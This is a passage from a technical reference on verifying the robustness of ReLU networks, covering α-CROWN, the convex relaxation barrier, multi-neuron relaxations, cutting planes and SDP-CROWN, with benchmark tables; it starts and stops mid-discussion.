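They also observed that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than an LP. An LP solver takes the neuron bounds l and u as fixed numbers, because treating them as variables would make the constraints non-linear. α-CROWN computes them with backward passes whose slopes are adjustable, so gradient-based optimisation can tighten the bounds of neurons in early layers whenever this improves the final result. In one of their examples, the optimised bound soon became tighter than the bound from an LP built on unoptimised neuron bounds. A new LP built on the optimised neuron bounds was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

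The second-layer example shows the same effect. An LP with interval bounds allows v = 1.125, while propagation with its own bounds allows only 0.5. Propagation loses this advantage if LPs also supply all the neuron bounds, because tighter neuron bounds always give a smaller triangle inside the old one. Solving LPs at every layer, which is the computation that took a thousand-node cluster, therefore gives bounds at least as tight as any α-CROWN can find.

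Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, rank the methods that avoid LPs from fastest and loosest to slowest and tightest: intervals, DeepPoly, and α-CROWN. In their formulation, DeepPoly is α-CROWN with no gradient steps.

### What current tools do

α-CROWN is now the standard choice. It underlies the two best performers in the 2024 and 2025 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, as LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out. One of these, α,β-CROWN, combines it with splitting into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a further use in the same tool: for smaller networks, α-CROWN supplies the neuron bounds and a solver then handles the exact mixed-integer program.

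Luna is a new C++ implementation of α-CROWN that avoids unnecessary computation. It first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network, which identifies many stable neurons. Their constraints are already exact, so their bounds need no further tightening. Luna also skips the backward pass for the first layer, where intervals are exact. Backward passes then tighten the bounds of the neurons that remain unstable, and a final pass bounds the output.

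When Luna optimises the slopes, it keeps a separate set for each layer whose bounds it is computing, since slopes that suit one bound may not suit another. For the same reason, it optimises the output's upper and lower bounds separately. The gradient depends only on the output bound, so a step can loosen some neurons' bounds. Luna prevents this by always using the tightest bounds found so far.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that α,β-CROWN relies on, on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025. Both tools took 20 optimisation steps, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The table gives average times in seconds for five of the sets, first on 40 CPU cores and then with an Nvidia A100 GPU.

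| Networks | Parameters | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 0.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 8.37 | 9.53 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 18.63 | 45.03 | 14.45 | 21.22 |

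On the smallest networks, most of the difference is start-up time. Luna starts in about half a second, while auto_LiRPA takes nearly five seconds to load Python and its libraries. Both tools were slower with a GPU at this scale. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the GPU made Luna more than three times faster. The real gain was larger, because the CPU averages include only problems that both tools finished, which excludes all the larger CIFAR-100 networks, where auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

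Luna and auto_LiRPA produced almost equally tight bounds. On the CPU, Luna's were tighter on average in five of the 11 sets, equal in four and very slightly looser in two. The largest difference was about 10%, on networks that approximate controllers. Luna returned bounds within the time limit for 1,974 of the 2,004 problems on the CPU, and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. With a GPU, both returned bounds for every problem. Many of these bounds may have been too loose to prove the property.

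Other recent work runs α-CROWN on larger networks and runs it many times. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses single α-CROWN passes to test the consequences of fixing a neuron's state in image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Together, these tests took 0.2% to 6% of the total running time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes splitting the input box into smaller boxes and bounding tens of thousands of them at once on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the computation over several GPUs for networks that strain a single one.

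Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation now scales to networks with millions of neurons. They also explain why the bounds are still loose after the slopes have been optimised. α-CROWN's lines would give the exact optimum for a layer if its pre-activations could take every combination of values between their bounds. In a real network most of those combinations never occur, but the lines still have to be valid for them.

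## How loose the relaxation is, and why

In the two-neuron network, the neuron bounds of −2 and 2 are exact, and each triangle is the smallest convex region that contains its ReLU. The relaxed maximum is still 3, while the true maximum is 2. Better bounds cannot remove this excess, so it helps to separate the looseness of each triangle from the looseness that arises when an LP combines many of them.

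### The gap at one neuron

The triangle's sloping side is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where its height is

g = |l|u / (|l| + u)

A neuron's gap, g, is 1 when its bounds are −2 and 2. Halving both bounds halves the gap and divides the triangle's area, |l|u/2, by four. A neuron that is only just unstable has a small gap. For example, with bounds of −0.01 and 10, g is just under 0.01. The number of unstable neurons is therefore only a rough guide to how loose a relaxation will be.

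### Neurons treated separately

At the LP's solution for the two-neuron network, each neuron has (z, a) = (1, 1.5). This point is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, with weight ¾ on (2, 2) and ¼ on (−2, 0). Each neuron can reach both points, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can exclude their average.

The two neurons cannot reach these points together, though, because both pre-activations equal 2 only if x₁ = 2, which is outside the input box. The LP in effect averages the network's behaviour at x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2, neither of which is permitted. Each triangle depends only on the range of its own pre-activation, so no constraint in the LP rules this out.

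### Error passed to later layers

Loose bounds on one layer enlarge the triangles in the next. They can also create triangles where none should exist, as when the always-inactive neuron v in the earlier example looked unstable.

A short calculation shows how these errors reach the output. Give the lower line of each unstable neuron the same slope as its upper line, s = u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does. Then, for every z between l and u,

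ReLU(z) = sz + e, with 0 ≤ e ≤ g

Substituting this backwards through the network expresses the output as a linear function of the input plus a sum of terms cⱼeⱼ, one for each unstable neuron j, where cⱼ is the coefficient that the backward pass gives to that neuron's output. The computed maximum therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most

|c₁|g₁ + |c₂|g₂ + …

Tang proves this bound in matrix form. It also holds for the LP if the LP uses the same neuron bounds, because each triangle lies inside the corresponding parallelogram. In the two-neuron network both coefficients and both gaps are 1, so the bound is 2, and the actual excess is 1.

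The coefficients are products of weights and slopes, so their size can grow or shrink with depth. Tang works out an extreme case in which every layer has d neurons, every weight is 1/dᵖ and there are no biases. Each layer then multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ. With 100 neurons per layer, the error shrinks a hundredfold per layer if p = 2 and grows tenfold if p = ½.

This result is narrower than it looks because the example leaves out how loose bounds make later neurons unstable. With non-negative weights and no biases, every neuron after the first layer is stable, so all the error arises in the first layer. Later layers rescale the error and the true output by the same factor, so the error relative to the output does not change with depth. We need measurements on trained networks to see how much the missing instability matters in practice.

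### The 2019 measurements

Salman and colleagues tested whether the fast methods were loose because they solved the relaxation only approximately or because the relaxation itself was loose. They used the slow method described earlier, which solves LPs for every neuron. The study took 22 CPU-years because it needed roughly 100 million LPs, each of which took seconds to solve.

In the first experiment, they measured robust error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misreads, either as they are or after some permitted change to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. They compared four methods:

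- an attack called PGD, which follows gradients to find harmful changes and so gives a lower bound on robust error;
- a MILP with a limit of one hour, which gives a lower bound from the counterexamples it finds and an upper bound from its proofs;
- the exact LP optimum, which gives an upper bound;
- Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, which gives a looser upper bound.

The networks were trained in three ways. Ordinary training used unaltered images, adversarial training used images altered by PGD, and certified training minimised Wong and Kolter's bound. The figures in the table are percentages of test images. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, except in the fourth row.

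| Training | Change per pixel | Error on unaltered images | Attack | MILP | LP | Fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 to 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Adversarial, one layer of 500 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 14.4 to 30.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
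| Certified | 0.3 | 39.2 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

In the third row, replacing the fast bound with the exact LP optimum lowers the upper bound from 71.3% to 61.6%. The MILP lowers it to 34.4% and might have lowered it further with more time. Solving the relaxation exactly therefore closes at most about a quarter of the gap between 71.3% and the true value, and the rest comes from the relaxation itself.

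The fourth row shows that treating neurons separately is enough to cause a large gap. The network has a single hidden layer, so the neuron bounds are exact and there is no later hidden layer for errors to reach. The LP still fails to prove robustness for at least 29% of the test images on which the network is robust.

The second experiment used ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest change per pixel that the LP could certify and the smallest change at which PGD succeeded. On the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest certified change. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

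The next table gives the median shortfall on the digits. The shortfall is the percentage by which the certified change is smaller than the attack's.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 neurons | 46 | 33 | 21 |
| 9 of 100 neurons | 57 | 64 | 26 |
| 9 of 500 neurons | 63 | 79 | no figure |

Deeper networks have larger shortfalls in every column, although the difference is small with certified training. Making the layers eight times wider raised the shortfall from 53% to 69% for ordinarily trained convolutional networks. Ten images is a small sample, and some of each shortfall may come from the attack missing a smaller harmful change. Untrained networks with random weights had shortfalls of 41% to 75%, so ordinary training is not what makes the relaxation loose.

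### What the barrier covers

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that the LP with triangles throughout gives the tightest bound possible for any method that goes through the network layer by layer and describes each ReLU only by its own pre-activation and output. These methods include Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the later α-CROWN. On most of the networks the researchers tested, this bound was still far from the true value.

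Dvijotham and colleagues proposed taking the dual of the exact, non-linear problem instead of the dual of its relaxation. For ReLU networks this does not give a tighter bound, since Salman and colleagues proved that the two duals have the same optimal value.

The theorem does not apply to exact solvers, to splitting into cases, or to relaxations that describe several neurons together. Semidefinite programming, for example, replaces the ReLU with quadratic constraints and can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer. It is sometimes tighter than the LP and sometimes looser. The theorem also does not imply that the LP is loose on every network, as the certified rows of the first table show.

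### Same function, different network

Two networks can compute the same function and still have relaxations of different tightness. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) ask which functions can be computed by at least one network that a given relaxation analyses precisely, meaning that the output range it finds equals the true range for every input box.

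For functions of a single input, the answers are fairly encouraging. Interval arithmetic can be precise for every piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but for no network that computes |x|. The triangle relaxation can also be precise for every convex piecewise linear function. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 1] the two sloping sides add up to

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

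which is the true maximum. Intervals give 2. The triangles succeed because both neurons reach their extreme pre-activations at the same two inputs, −1 and 1. Each sloping side touches its ReLU at both of those inputs, so their sum is exact there, and a convex function has its maximum at one end of the interval.

With two inputs, different neurons can reach their extremes at different corners of the box, and even one ReLU is enough to cause trouble. Take

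max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

with x and y between 0 and 1. The pre-activation x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows the ReLU to output up to (x − y + 1)/2. The output can then reach (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids this problem. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so there is a small box somewhere on the diagonal x = y in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside that box, they replace the whole network with a linear function plus one ReLU of x − y, without loosening the triangle analysis. The calculation above, scaled to the size of the box, then shows that the analysis is not precise.

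Because the condition is "for every input box", the proof guarantees an error only on at least one box, and both the box and the error may be tiny. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that any continuous function on a bounded, closed region has a ReLU approximation on which even interval arithmetic is accurate to within any chosen tolerance. In principle, a designer can therefore make the looseness as small as desired, but the known constructions need ever wider networks as the tolerance shrinks, and these may become impractically large.

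### Training for a tight relaxation

Certified training is designed to produce such networks by including the verifier's bound in the training loss. Reducing this upper bound on the error requires small gaps and small coefficients, so training favours weights that leave few neurons unstable and pass on little relaxation error. This explains the certified rows in the first table. At a change of 0.1, the LP's upper bound is 17.2% and the true robust error is 14.5%, which is known because the MILP finished within the time limit.

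Certified training tightened the LP's bound but made the networks less accurate. Among the two-layer networks, error on unaltered digits rose from 2.1% with ordinary training to 4.1% with certified training for changes of 0.1, and to 39.2% for changes of 0.3. In the last case the bound was within half a percentage point of the true value, but the network misclassified too many unaltered digits to be of much use.

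Since then the loss of accuracy has shrunk sharply for digits, but it is still large for photographs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares several current methods, all tuned under the same rules. The table shows its results for SABR, one of the strongest. During training, SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around a harmful input found by an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. The proofs come from α,β-CROWN with case splitting.

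| Images | Change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 82.0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 40.6 | 28.9 |

On CIFAR-10, requiring robustness to image changes four times as large lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 27 percentage points. Kaulen and colleagues say that networks with certified training are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. They also find little progress at the larger change size since interval-based training began, with a well-tuned version of the original method performing about as well as its successors.

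These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they tuned on separate images, nearly all the CIFAR-10 results got worse.

The leading methods train with intervals, even though these are the loosest of the common bounds. According to work by Jovanović and colleagues, discussed by Baader and colleagues, tighter relaxations give training objectives that are harder to optimise. Networks trained with intervals are also comparatively easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit for each proof from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy.

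### Is the looseness inherent?

For the network y + ReLU(x − y), one more inequality removes the excess entirely:

ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y

The inequality holds throughout the box, since x is at most 1 when the neuron is active and y is at most 1 when it is not. Adding y to both sides shows that the output is at most 1, which is exact. The inequality is linear, but it involves y as well as the neuron's own pre-activation, so the barrier does not apply. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this argument to the maximum of any number of inputs. The looseness that Salman and colleagues measured therefore comes from describing each ReLU through a single pre-activation, which linear programming does not require.

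A weaker limit applies to convex relaxations more generally. Mao and colleagues construct a network in which one layer has two outputs, (u₁, u₂), that can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, and the network's true minimum output is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time must therefore allow an output of 0, even if it describes all the neurons in each layer jointly and as tightly as possible.

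Relaxing several layers together does not eliminate looseness unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues prove that if only a fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is relaxed together, the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks. A relaxation of all the layers together can be exact, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it, but that region is hard to compute.

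These worst-case results show that every such relaxation fails on some network, but not how often it fails on networks people train. Mao and colleagues also show that a verifier can regain exactness by dividing the input region into convex pieces whose images remain convex at every layer. Under the stopping rules they analyse, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs at most as many pieces in the worst case as a single-neuron relaxation, and exponentially fewer on some networks.

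## Adding constraints that tighten the relaxation

The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only its pre-activation z. The linear program also has variables for the neuron's inputs and for the other neurons in the layer, so extra linear inequalities can use these. There are far too many valid inequalities to include them all, so the methods below differ mainly in which ones they choose.

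### Using all of a neuron's inputs

In the two-neuron network, a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. Two inequalities always hold:

a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂

If the neuron is active, a₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₂ ≤ 1. If it is inactive, a₁ = 0, which is at most 1 + x₁ because x₁ ≥ −1. The other inequality follows in the same way. For the second neuron, a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same reasoning gives a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Therefore

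y = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2

which is the true maximum. The triangles alone gave 3. The average of the two inequalities for a₁ is a₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is exactly the sloping side of its triangle, so the triangle is a weaker consequence of the pair.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found every inequality of this type for a neuron with n inputs, each between known limits. Their formula is easier to read in different variables. Let rᵢ be the width of the range of wᵢxᵢ, the amount that input i contributes to z. Let tᵢ run from 0, where that contribution is smallest, to 1, where it is largest. If l and u are the interval bounds on z, then

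z = l + r₁t₁ + … + rₙtₙ and u = l + r₁ + … + rₙ

Now divide the total u among the inputs as weights c₁, …, cₙ, where each cᵢ lies between 0 and rᵢ. For every such division,

a ≤ c₁t₁ + … + cₙtₙ

The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds when the neuron is inactive. When the neuron is active, a = z, and z equals u minus the sum of the terms rᵢ(1 − tᵢ). Replacing each rᵢ with the smaller cᵢ can only increase this value, and the result is the right-hand side.

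Dividing u in proportion to the rᵢ gives the triangle's sloping side again. The tightest inequality at a particular point puts as much weight as possible on the input with the smallest tᵢ, then on the next smallest, until the weights add up to u. In the two-neuron network, r₁ = r₂ = u = 2, so all the weight goes to one input. If that is the first input, the upper bound on a is 2t₁ = 1 + x₁. Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's graph over the box.

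The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with n. A neuron with 20 inputs can have about 1.8 million, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. A verifier can avoid listing them all by starting with the triangles, solving the LP, adding an inequality that the solution violates, and solving again. It can find the most violated inequality by sorting the inputs by tᵢ and assigning weight in that order. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also show how to avoid the full sort, so that the search takes time proportional to n.

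Anderson and colleagues had earlier found a mixed-integer encoding with an equally tight relaxation, but it needs one more variable per neuron. The newer inequalities use only the original variables, so they also work in bound propagation.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both uses. Their LP method, OptC2V, adds violated inequalities in three rounds. Their propagation method, FastC2V, computes a bound with an ordinary backward pass, then runs forwards to find the neuron values that attain it. Wherever these values violate one of the new inequalities, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line, and another backward pass computes a new bound. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, so no method can prove more than that number robust.

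| Network | Change per pixel | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP with triangles | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 746 |
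| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the full triangle LP on six of the seven networks, and was faster on all seven. On the 9 × 200 network, it took an average of 57 seconds per image, while the LP took 2,825. One well-chosen inequality per neuron was therefore usually more effective than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the plain LP. It gained least on the last two networks, whose training had already made them easier to verify. On the other five, it still verified fewer than 70% of the images on which the attack failed.

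### Joint constraints on several neurons

Inequalities that each involve only one neuron cannot express how two neurons depend on each other. Mao and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If x lies between −1 and 1, the triangles allow one copy to output ½ at x = 0 while the other outputs 0, so the relaxed difference ranges from −½ to ½. Each neuron has only one input, so the inequalities of the previous section add nothing to the triangle. A constraint on both outputs can require them to be equal.

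The k-ReLU method of Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, finds constraints on groups of k neurons in the same layer. They illustrate it with the two neurons used throughout this reference. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, but the pair (z₁, z₂) stays inside a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Over this diamond, the outputs satisfy

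2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this is the same as a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁. Because x₁ ≤ 1, it gives ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, so a single joint constraint also lowers the LP's maximum from 3 to 2.

The joint constraint is stronger in the interior of the box. Suppose we maximise y − x₁ instead of y. The joint constraint gives the true maximum, 1. The inequalities for separate neurons give 2, because they allow a₁ = a₂ = 1 at x = (0, 0).

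In general, k-ReLU works in three steps:

1. It groups the unstable neurons, putting those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, it bounds the sums and differences of the pre-activations. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3ᵏ − 1 such expressions.
3. It cuts the resulting region into 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of neuron states, and computes the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over all of them.

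Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the output box for an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. It fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Because the output has ten dimensions, the reduction from triangles to groups of three is equivalent to making each of the ten ranges only about eight times narrower.

Their verifier, kPoly, proved 441, 369, 574, 506, 347, 736 and 399 images robust on the seven networks in the table above, in the same order. OptC2V did better on five of them, even though it treats each neuron separately. Neither approach is always at least as tight as the other. The network for max(x, y) from the previous section, y + ReLU(x − y), has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities include the one that made that example exact, ReLU(x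 − y) ≤ 1 − y.

Computing the smallest convex region exactly becomes too expensive as k grows, so later methods approximate it from outside. PRIMA, published in 2022, is one of them. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, present a faster method called WraLU, which handles one output at a time. The graph of a₁ = ReLU(z₁) over the diamond consists of two flat pieces, a₁ = 0 and a₁ = z₁, which form the underside of the region. WraLU draws planes through an outer edge of one piece and a corner of the other, and discards any plane that cuts through the graph. Their worked example uses the same diamond with one corner cut off, and two of the planes that remain give

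2a₁ ≤ 2 + z₁ + z₂ and 2a₁ ≤ 2 + z₁ − z₂

Substituting for z₁ and z₂ turns these into a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, the inequalities we started with. WraLU then repeats the process for a₂, starting from the region it has just built.

On random regions with two to four dimensions, WraLU's approximation had 5% to 20% of the triangle relaxation's volume and 40% to 70% of PRIMA's. WraLU ran up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's procedure and produced up to 30% fewer constraints. With WraLU, the PRIMA verifier proved about as many images robust in as little as half the time.

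### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

A large network has many groups of neurons, and each group adds constraints to every later LP. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. It selects these neurons with a rule adapted from those that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since both tasks require finding the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most.

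For each unstable neuron and each of its possible states, the method computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. The neuron's score is the average width of the output range obtained by combining the bounds for the different states. The method then selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

For two chosen neurons, the constraints have the form

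±(a₁ − s₁z₁) ± (a₂ − s₂z₂) ≤ d

Two neurons give four combinations of signs. The method uses each combination twice, once with the slopes of the neurons' upper lines and once with the slopes of their lower lines. Three neurons give 20 combinations for each set of slopes, because some constraints involve only two of the three. Four neurons would give 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

The method finds d by bounding the left-hand side with backward passes, one for each combination of the chosen neurons' states. In the two-neuron network, with both signs positive and both slopes equal to ½, the left-hand side equals x₁ if both neurons are active, x₂ if only the first is, −x₂ if only the second is, and −x₁ if neither is. Its maximum is 1 in every case, so d = 1, which gives the joint constraint that Singh and colleagues found. The triangles alone would give d = 2.

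Once the verifier has a joint constraint, it can include it in a backward pass by giving it a multiplier γ ≥ 0. The constraint says that 1 − (a₁ − z₁/2) − (a₂ − z₂/2) is never negative, so adding γ times this amount to y still gives an upper bound on y:

y ≤ (1 − γ)(a₁ + a₂) + γ(1 + x₁)

For γ between 0 and 1, substituting the triangles' upper lines for a₁ and a₂ gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 − γ ≤ 3 − γ. This bound falls from the old value of 3 at γ = 0 to the true maximum of 2 at γ = 1. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can adjust γ as they adjust the slopes in α-CROWN.

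Shmuel and Katz use these multipliers to compute each new joint constraint from the earlier ones. They then tighten the individual neuron bounds by solving LPs that contain all the constraints. They repeat this procedure for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round improves nothing.

They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that searches over neuron states, but used the method only for the initial bounds and DeepPoly for all later ones. For each query, Marabou had to determine within 14,100 seconds whether small changes to one MNIST image could move the network's output by more than a set amount. The table shows how many queries each version solved. The last column is for their own variant, which computes joint constraints for nearly all the neurons.

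| Activation functions in the network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, product and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
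| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The chosen-neuron version solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of the 99 extra queries came from a single network. None of the networks uses only ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so it also has two linear pieces and the same relaxation problem. On the network with four ReLU layers, a sign layer and a maximum layer, joint constraints solved no extra queries. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with k-ReLU, PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work, so the experiment mainly shows that, within Marabou, adding a few joint constraints can work better than adding none or too many.

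### Cutting planes from other sources

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every exact solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. MILP solvers have long generated cuts automatically. GCP-CROWN, introduced in 2022, takes cuts from such a solver and gives each one a multiplier in bound propagation. The cuts can involve neurons in different layers, so Mao and colleagues classify the method as a loose form of relaxing the whole network at once.

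BICCOS, a successor from 2024, also obtains cuts from case splitting. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample makes neurons 1 and 2 both active. Then every counterexample satisfies δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the neurons' binary variables in the exact encoding. The verifier can add this cut to all remaining cases.

Cuts have so far helped little when the input region is a ball instead of a box. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these tools on nine networks. On the smallest, a fully connected MNIST network, case splitting alone (β-CROWN) verified 36% of the images, BICCOS 38% and GCP-CROWN 41%. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, cuts added at most one percentage point. The MILP solver had the ball as a constraint in these tests. Chiu and colleagues omit GCP-CROWN from their 2026 follow-up, saying it cannot generate proper cuts for ball-shaped regions.

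### Round input regions

A ball of radius ρ contains every input whose Euclidean distance from the original input x₀ is at most ρ. The last step of a backward pass handles a ball exactly, because the maximum of c·x over the ball is c·x₀ + ρ√(c₁² + c₂² + …). The looseness comes from the lines that bound each neuron's output, which have to hold over a whole box of pre-activations. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners at distance ρ√n from the centre, which is 28ρ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels.

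Consider n neurons that output ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(xₙ), with inputs in a ball of radius ρ centred at zero. Each upper line is xᵢ/2 + ρ/2, so bound propagation gives

ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ) ≤ (x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 + nρ/2

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and lowers the constant. ReLU(xᵢ) − xᵢ/2 equals |xᵢ|/2, and the sum of the |xᵢ| is at most ρ√n in the ball, so the constant can be reduced by a factor of √n, from nρ/2 to ρ√n/2. With two neurons and ρ = 1, the largest value of the right-hand side over the disc falls from about 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum.

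SDP-CROWN applies this idea at any layer by giving the ball constraint one multiplier per layer, λ > 0. In the example, |xᵢ|/2 ≤ λxᵢ²/2 + 1/(8λ) for every λ, and summing over the neurons gives a constant of λρ²/2 + n/(8λ). The best λ reduces this to ρ√n/2. Chiu and colleagues derived the general formula from semidefinite programming, which can represent products of variables. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons and takes time that grows as n³, whereas their formula adds only λ. They prove the factor of √n for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence is experimental.

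Their largest test network had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, while attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to verify 47.5% of the images. On the smallest network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%, compared with 41% for GCP-CROWN and 53% for a full semidefinite relaxation, which took about 18 minutes per image.

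Without this retraining, SDP-CROWN is much looser. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is thin, most of the larger one lies outside it. The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted ellipsoid and also optimises the slopes, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN's family of lines. The table shows the percentage of images verified on networks without the retraining.

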